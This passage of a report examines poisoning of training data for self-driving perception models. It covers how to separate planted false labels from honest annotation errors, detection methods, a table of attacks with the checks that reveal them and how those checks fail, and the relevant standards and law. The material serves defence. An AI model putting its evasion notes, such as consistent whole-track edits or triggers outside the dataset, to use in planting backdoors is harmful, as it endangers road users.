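Most errors that such a review finds will be honest mistakes. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) examined data that leading commercial vendors had annotated and found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from Lyft's public driving dataset. In one 15-second scene from an internal dataset, the vendor had missed 24 objects. The researchers appear to have chosen a scene that had failed an audit, so it may be worse than average, though they believed their results on it would hold more widely.

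Researchers have checked KITTI repeatedly, with very different results:

- *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that at least 18 per cent of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.
- *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes the correction of 97 images, in which the number of boxes rose from 566 to 955. Of the 430 added boxes, 425 were for cars, mostly distant, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.
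- *AutoVDC* (2025) identifies only 39 wrong annotations in its KITTI test set, including badly placed boxes and a van labelled as a car.
- The 2026 audit by Penquitt and colleagues raised the number of objects in the training images from 39,597 to 63,348, an increase of 60 per cent. In Cityscapes the increase was 5.1 per cent.

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. *AutoVDC* counts wrong annotations but not objects that have no annotation. The figure of 60 per cent includes many small objects in regions that KITTI's publishers had marked "don't care" because they had not labelled everything there. In a stricter count, Penquitt and colleagues included only errors on objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to at least 80 per cent of annotators. Missing boxes then came to 2.4 per cent of KITTI's original annotations, badly placed boxes to 5.5 per cent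 and wrong classes to 1.2 per cent.

Even by the stricter count, there are 3,614 errors in 7,481 images, about one for every two images. At that rate, the carmaker's million frames would contain about 480,000 accidental errors. If an attacker added 250 false labels, only about one error in 1,900 would be deliberate. An annotator caught adding a false label could therefore plausibly call it a mistake.

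Poison is easier to recognise from a pattern across many errors than from a single one. Honest mistakes are most common on small, hidden and crowded objects. The carmaker has more reason to suspect poisoning if one annotator repeatedly makes the same mistake on large, clear objects, or if errors keep occurring near the same unusual object. To find these patterns, it has to record who made each error, what kind it was and what else was in the scene.

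These checks also find honest labelling errors. Unlabelled pedestrians and badly placed boxes can make a detector worse whether they are accidental or deliberate, and relabelling fixes them in either case. A company can therefore pay for the checks and the relabelling as ordinary quality control, even if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

Software can help choose which frames to review first. In the 2026 audit, the simplest method worked best. The researchers ran Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, and listed its detections that had no matching annotation, with the most confident first. At the best cut-off for each dataset, this list contained 62 per cent of the errors in KITTI and 44 per cent of those in Cityscapes. Real errors made up 57 per cent of the entries for KITTI and 28 per cent for Cityscapes. Three specialised methods that had worked well on artificial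 errors did worse. Another advantage of a detector trained on other data is that it has not learned the vendors' mistakes, although its own training data may include poisoned web pictures.

### Comparing frames, sensors and maps

A false label may look reasonable in one frame but conflict with the frames before and after it. Kang and colleagues built a program called Fixy to find such conflicts. It matches human labels with a model's predictions wherever their boxes overlap by more than half, then links each object's boxes across frames into a track. It learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each kind of object. If the model detects something of plausible size and speed that has no human label, the annotator has probably missed it.

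In one of their examples, the model sees an unlabelled truck in two frames. The program gives its two measured volumes the likelihoods 0.37 and 0.39, and its speed 0.21. The score of the track is the average of their logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 0.37+\ln 0.39+\ln 0.21}{3}\approx-1.17$$

The program uses the score, which has no meaning by itself, to rank suspicious tracks so that reviewers see the most plausible ones first. On the Lyft data, 69 per cent of the top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32 to 39 per cent for hand-written rules. In the internal scene with 24 missed objects, the top ten suggestions for each class included 18 of them. Fixy processes a 15-second scene in less than five seconds, so one processor core could check all 25,000 of the carmaker's clips in about two days.

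Kang and colleagues also looked for gaps within a track, where an annotator had labelled an object in some frames but not in others. They found only one in the two datasets. Honest annotators seem to miss an object altogether more often than they miss it in a single frame. If a pedestrian's box disappears for one frame and then returns, the carmaker should therefore take the gap more seriously than an ordinary missing label.

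An attacker can avoid this check by changing a whole track consistently. Errors in objects that appear only briefly are also hard to catch, since Fixy ignores tracks with only one or two observations. The model must be reasonably independent of the labels being checked, because one trained on poisoned labels may reproduce the error Fixy is supposed to find.

Some datasets don't let a reviewer compare annotations across frames. TuSimple, the dataset in the lane attack, contains 20-frame clips with only the last frame annotated. The reviewer could still compare the images. If the attacker pasted cones only into the last frame, the cones would be missing from the frame just before it.

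Comparing data from different sensors can also reveal poisoning. If an attacker shrinks a car's box, as in BadFusion, LiDAR points from the car's body will lie outside the new box. The vanishing rider in BadDreamer has no LiDAR points, and the points Mirage adds do not appear in the camera image.

The added points should also look wrong in the scan itself, because a LiDAR sensor measures along a regular set of beam angles and points scattered inside a sphere will not follow that pattern. Parsons and Li did not test either comparison. A careful attacker could move the points onto the beams, and a real object mounted on a car would appear correctly in both the image and the scan.

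The carmaker can compare the lane line annotations with a map. This should make it easy to find a boundary that veers into the next lane on a straight motorway. But roadworks will cause false alarms, and a map made from the same annotations would repeat their errors.

### What the network receives

Reviewers should also view each sampled image at the size the network uses, with the annotation drawn on it, to catch pictures hidden by an image-scaling attack. The carmaker has to repeat this check whenever it changes the image size or the shrinking function. As a further precaution, Han and colleagues suggest randomly cropping each image before shrinking it. This may stop the software from picking out the attacker's pixels, but they did not test it.

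### Comparing vendors

To compare the vendors, the carmaker sends both the same 10,000 frames without telling them which frames are shared. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) classifies annotation errors based on a study of six companies and four research institutes. Practitioners considered this shared vocabulary helpful for reviewing suppliers.

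Suppose vendor A has poisoned 250 of its 500,000 frames. If the shared set comes entirely from vendor A's frames, it will contain about five of the poisoned ones. At the error rate of the stricter KITTI count, it will also contain nearly 10,000 honest errors by the two vendors together. The carmaker therefore has to sort the disagreements by class, annotator and type of error, and have a third person settle the suspicious ones. The method fails if both vendors accept the same false draft or pass the work to the same subcontractor. Honest vendors can also disagree because their instructions differ, for example about whether to label a pedestrian who is almost completely hidden.

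### Training with and without each source

The carmaker then trains one model on all the data and three more, each without one of the sources (vendor A, vendor B or the public dataset). If an error disappears when one source is missing, that source probably caused it. This takes much less computation than testing each example separately, as the spam filter's defence did, but each model still has to be trained several times because random variation can produce small differences.

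Leaving out vendor A also removes half the data, which may make the model worse at detecting rare objects even if none of that data was poisoned. The carmaker therefore needs to train a comparison model with 500,000 frames removed at random from all sources. The four models can also process unlabelled recordings from the fleet. If only the models trained with vendor A's labels miss a pedestrian, a reviewer should look at that scene. This could reveal a backdoor even if nobody has guessed its trigger, provided the trigger appears in the recordings.

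The comparison has to include a score for each class, because overall accuracy can stay high even when a model fails on a rare class. Misclassifying every example of a class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test set. Trucks made up 2.7 per cent of the sound recordings in Dahme's study, so a model that misclassified every truck would lose at most 2.7 percentage points.

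Dahme changed 48 of about 9,600 labels from "truck" to "car" and reports that the model then classified 95.7 per cent of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. The 48 labels probably did not cause all of this error. If the clean model had recognised the trucks, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points unless other classes improved. The error on trucks was also just as high with a stated 192 changed labels, although the training set contained only about 182 trucks. Cars made up 84 per cent of the recordings, so the clean model may already have classified most trucks as cars. Dahme gives the clean model's rate of this error only as approximately zero. Per-class scores for both models would have settled the question.

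### Rare objects and a trusted test set

Ordinary test scenes are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, but an attacker who plants a backdoor through the dataset has to put the trigger into some of the training frames. The carmaker can therefore search its frames for unusual objects, such as a fallen cone beside an upright one, a bright sticker on a sign or a strange frame on a bicycle rack. Testers then place each object in otherwise ordinary scenes, digitally or on a closed track, and compare the model's output with and without it.

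Whoever makes the list may not recognise the trigger, especially if only the arrangement of ordinary objects is unusual, as with the cones. The search would miss a faint pixel pattern, or a trigger that comes from downloaded weights instead of the dataset. Testers also need to run the same scenes on a model trained without the suspect source.

The carmaker also needs a test set that neither vendor has seen. Its own staff choose scenes from places that do not appear in the training data, annotate them and store them separately. If the detector makes no serious mistakes in 300 randomly chosen scenes, the carmaker can be about 95 per cent confident that the detector makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1 per cent of similar scenes.

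The 2026 audit by Penquitt and colleagues shows how much a test score can depend on who labelled the test set. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels but 26.7 against the researchers' corrected ones. Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The researchers say that the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same across datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO went from fourth of six to first. Detectors that had learned KITTI's own labelling habits scored higher against the original labels. Similarly, a test set labelled by a dishonest vendor can give higher scores to detectors that have learned the vendor's labelling.

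A trusted set will still contain mistakes. The researchers reviewed 600 KITTI images and estimated that their corrected labels missed 11.6 per cent of visible objects, compared with 41.5 per cent for the original labels. Staff should therefore check the detector's apparent mistakes before counting them, because some will be correct detections of objects the annotators missed.

### Removing a source

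If a check reveals poison, the carmaker has to be able to remove its source and retrain. Deleting vendor B's 450,000 frames is not enough if the annotation model has learned from vendor B's corrections, because that model also drafted labels for vendor A. Augmented copies and generated scenes may also derive from the deleted frames. The provenance records therefore have to link each source to everything made from it, including earlier versions of the model.

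The carmaker also has to restart from weights saved before it trained on the suspect source, since further training on clean data may leave a backdoor in place. It should rehearse this before an emergency. If it finds that it cannot manage without vendor B's frames, it can keep the original recordings and pay someone else to annotate them.

### Which check finds which attack

The table lists the attacks described so far. "None reliably" means that a check may find some versions of the attack, but the carmaker could run every check and still miss it.

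| Attack | Check most likely to reveal it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary emails | Training with and without them | Too slow for single examples in a large network |
| Flipped labels | Relabelling a sample, and scores for each class | A few flips look like honest mistakes |
| Crafted digit with a false label | Relabelling a sample | The image may pass for poor handwriting |
| Sticker on a sign with a false label | Relabelling a sample | The sample may contain no poisoned sign |
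| Faint patterns on every sign | Trusted test set | The test images may contain the same patterns |
| Cones or mud with false lane lines | Comparison with the original files, nearby frames and a map | A vendor that records the data can alter the originals too |
| Cones hidden until the image shrinks | Inspection after resizing | Reviewers may use a different shrinking function |
| Shrunken or missing LiDAR boxes | Comparison with LiDAR points and nearby frames | The attacker may change the whole track |
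| LiDAR files with half their points removed | Comparison with the original hashes | The files may be damaged before the first hash |
| Web pictures replaced after publication | Comparison with the publisher's hashes | Many publishers provide none |
| Rider who vanishes from a video | Comparison of camera and LiDAR | The data may have no matching scans |
| Backdoor in augmentation code | Inspection of the code and the images it produces | The altered images may look normal |
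| Focused emails against one message | None reliably | The test messages seldom resemble the target |
| Faint changes to correctly labelled images | None reliably | Hashes help only if the attacker made the changes after receipt |
| Mirage's cluster of LiDAR points | None reliably | Sensor comparison may find edited scans, but not a real object |
| Backdoor in downloaded weights or an encoder | None reliably | The fault lies outside the dataset |

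## What standards and law ask of training data for vehicles

The law requires few of these checks. The most detailed expectations come from technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main standard for training data is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2024. ISO can publish a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full international standard, and it already plans to revise this one.

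### The dataset lifecycle

Abbaspour and colleagues describe how to build a driving dataset under ISO/PAS 8800, which divides the work into six phases:

1. **Requirements.** Developers specify what the data must contain so that the vehicle can drive safely in its intended conditions.
2. **Design.** They plan which data to record, simulate or augment, and which metadata to keep.
3. **Implementation.** They collect, clean and annotate the data.
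4. **Verification.** They check whether the dataset meets its written requirements.
5. **Validation.** They check whether it is good enough for its intended use.
6. **Maintenance.** They update it as roads, vehicles and the model change.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the clauses that anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet. These clauses require developers to analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and link each dataset requirement to the safety requirement behind it.

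These practices may be new to many companies. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) found that general AI standards increasingly included data-driven, iterative processes, but the automotive sector had not yet adopted them.

### From a hazard to a requirement for pedestrians

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of hazards, such as an automated car hitting a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, to two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example because a working camera cannot see far enough in fog.

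That analysis should give the detector a target, such as finding a certain share of pedestrians who are up to 70 per cent hidden. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes such targets already exist, but that they do not exist for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves in some conditions but may prompt a person to take over.

The developers then consider how the dataset could cause a missed pedestrian. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. For example, there might be no half-hidden pedestrians at night, or the boxes drawn by annotators might be wrong. Fault tree analysis starts from the collision and works back to possible causes in the data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that requirements should also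 draw on weaknesses discovered while vehicles are in use.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example requirement: the dataset must include annotated pedestrians who are no more than 70 per cent hidden. One way to measure this is to compare the visible pixels with the number the whole person would fill. If 620 of 2,000 pixels are visible, the hidden share is

$$1-\frac{620}{2000}=69\%$$

and the example passes. With 590 visible pixels the share is 70.5 per cent, and it fails. Abbaspour and colleagues verify the requirement with values around the limit. Annotations of 69.8, 69.9 and 70.0 per cent pass, while 70.1 and 70.2 fail. An annotation of 70.0 also fails if the annotator measured it incorrectly.

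These tests show whether the software enforces the limit, but the requirement does little to reduce the hazard. The requirement sets a maximum but no minimum, so a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would satisfy it. A better requirement might specify at least 2,000 pedestrians who are 30 to 70 per cent hidden, 500 of them at night, with errors in at most 1 per cent of the boxes. Developers could verify this by counting annotations and relabelling a random sample. To validate the dataset, they would train the detector and test it on half-hidden pedestrians in places not in the training data.

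A poisoned dataset could meet even the better requirement. It would allow errors in one per cent of 2,000 boxes, or 20 boxes, and Han and colleagues needed only 20 falsely annotated images to plant a backdoor in their lane detectors. A limit on the error rate works reasonably well for scattered honest mistakes, but it also allows 20 errors that all occur next to the same unusual object.

### Insufficient data or deliberate tampering

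ISO/PAS 8800 is mainly about insufficient data. ISO describes its scope as unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. According to the document's introduction, the safety analysis focuses on insufficiencies. Its table of related documents omits ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard.

The standard's dataset properties include integrity, which Abbaspour and colleagues interpret as protection against data corruption and processing errors. They leave dataset security to future research. A developer can still use this property to justify hashing every frame, because hashes reveal both accidental and deliberate changes. The properties also include independence between training and test data, which is a reason to keep annotation vendors away from the test set.

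Poisoning is also hard to place under the other standards. A poisoned detector has no broken part and behaves as it was trained to, so its errors resemble the insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434.

BSI's *Road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* describes ISO/SAE 21434 as covering electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, including their components and interfaces, without prescribing specific technology. A company following it lists what an attacker might damage, works out possible attacks, rates their likely harm and difficulty, and decides what to do about each. The trained model in the car falls within this scope. An annotation firm's computers are not part of the vehicle, so the company has to recognise for itself that an attacker could reach the model through them. Some in the industry already do. GlobalPlatform's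 *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) lists data poisoning as a threat and data validation as a countermeasure.

In practice, the cybersecurity team would work out who could tamper with the data, and the safety team would specify what the data must contain and how the detector must perform. The two teams have to share their findings.

Hawkins's worked example shows how both teams could miss an attack. A detector for British traffic signs is trained on about 52,000 images from German roads. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use, train their annotators and check a random sample of bounding boxes. People outside the development team create the final verification data. These steps would also help against some kinds of poisoning.

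To save time, however, the developers start from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes and describes no search for a backdoor in the weights. One safety requirement is that the detector must find stop signs in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A detector that always missed the sign at one junction could still pass if that junction supplied fewer than 5 per cent of those frames. Hawkins limits the example to errors caused by functional insufficiencies, which excludes attacks, so a company that used it as a template would need to add coverage of attacks.

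### UN rules for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. The EU has applied it to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. It must also assess the risks to each type of vehicle and show how it manages risks from suppliers and service providers. Many companies use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet these duties.

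Regulation 155 does not mention training data. Its Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including attacks through back-end servers and the manipulation of software before an otherwise sound update. A poisoned model arguably counts as manipulated software, because the poisoning would happen before the carmaker correctly signed and delivered the model. An assessor could therefore ask whether the manufacturer has considered poisoning, but the regulation requires no records or tests of datasets.

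A second regulation, number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), will cover vehicles that drive themselves. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations received the draft on 28 July, and countries can object within six months of its notification (United Nations, 2026). An official in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

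Under these rules, manufacturers will have to provide evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, meet strict criteria for the credibility of their tests, monitor the system's performance on the road, and have their safety management audited. The Korea Herald's account of the main requirements does not mention training data. An assessor could still ask why the manufacturer trusts its data if the safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe, relies on a well-trained detector. The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems, so many cars with learned perception models will fall outside them.

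Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* explains the safety case, safety management and simulation requirements, but it creates no new obligations.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is more specific. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to govern their training, validation and test data. Their practices must cover the data's origin, annotation and cleaning, possible biases, and any gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The article addresses data quality and does not mention attackers.

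Article 15(5) requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data, which it calls data poisoning, or on pretrained components, which it calls model poisoning. The article's first sentence requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits an intruder better than an annotation firm the provider has hired. The sentence about data poisoning, however, is not limited to unauthorised third parties. A draft European standard, *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, repeats the list of attacks and is meant to set out organisational and technical solutions.

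Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. A perception system can count as high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of the vehicle. But Section B of Annex I lists the EU's main vehicle-approval laws, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144. For products under these laws, Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024 applies only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112, plus a conditional rule on regulatory sandboxes (test environments).

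The AI Act's high-risk requirements can still influence vehicle law indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components under the two vehicle regulations. This duty binds only the Commission, which has considerable freedom in how it takes the requirements into account. Until the Commission adopts such rules, Article 15(5) does not oblige a carmaker to protect a type-approved vehicle's training data from poisoning.

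The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the management of road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. A roadside system that controls traffic may therefore have to comply with Articles 10 and 15 from December 2027. The perception model in a car will not become directly subject to those articles on either date.

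### Guidance from NIST and CISA

Two American publications from 2025 offer more practical advice, though neither is binding. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, including whether the attacker controls the labels. It also discusses defences against each kind of poisoning and their limits. A carmaker could use it to write a threat model and to question a supplier who claims that one filter stops all poisoning.

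*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Its recommendations for the daily handling of data include recording provenance, checking hashes, signing each revision, restricting access and deleting old data securely. It also covers web images that someone replaces after publication, and it advises customers to have dataset and model suppliers certify that their products contain no known compromised data.

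NIST's taxonomy covers attacks and defences much more fully than the CISA sheet, but it mostly lacks the handling procedures that the sheet provides. Unlike ISO/PAS 8800, neither document links a missing or false annotation to a particular road hazard.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), a report from the European standards body ETSI, covers cryptographic protection and the analysis of datasets and models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends systematically validating the security of AI models and data for autonomous driving.

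### What an assessor could demand to see

The table gives the position in October 2026 for a car with type approval in the EU.

| Document | Status for the carmaker | What an assessor could demand |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding | Risk assessment, supplier controls and security test results |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | Once it applies, the safety case and an audit of safety management |
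| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(5) | Not directly applicable | Nothing under these articles |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Dataset requirements, safety analyses and verification results, if the carmaker claims to follow it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, but often used to meet Regulation 155 | The analysis of threats and how the carmaker dealt with them |
| NIST and CISA guidance | Advice | Nothing, unless a contract requires it |

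For high-risk systems that the AI Act covers in full, the provider's technical documentation must describe where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned. An independent body assessing such a system can also access the training data itself if the assessment requires it. Regulation 155 gives vehicle assessors no comparable right specific to training data.

The assessor has to start from the manufacturer's risk assessment. If the assessment lists poisoning, the assessor can ask for evidence that the countermeasures work, such as hash records, relabelling results, or a comparison of models trained with and without one vendor's data. If it does not, the assessor can ask how the manufacturer ruled poisoning out when outside firms can change its annotations.

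A carmaker can require more of its suppliers by contract than the law requires of the carmaker. Its contract with an annotation firm can require the firm to name its subcontractors, record who drew each box, and return only annotations. The contract can also allow the carmaker to relabel a sample and reject the delivery. Such terms make the advice in the CISA sheet binding on the firm.
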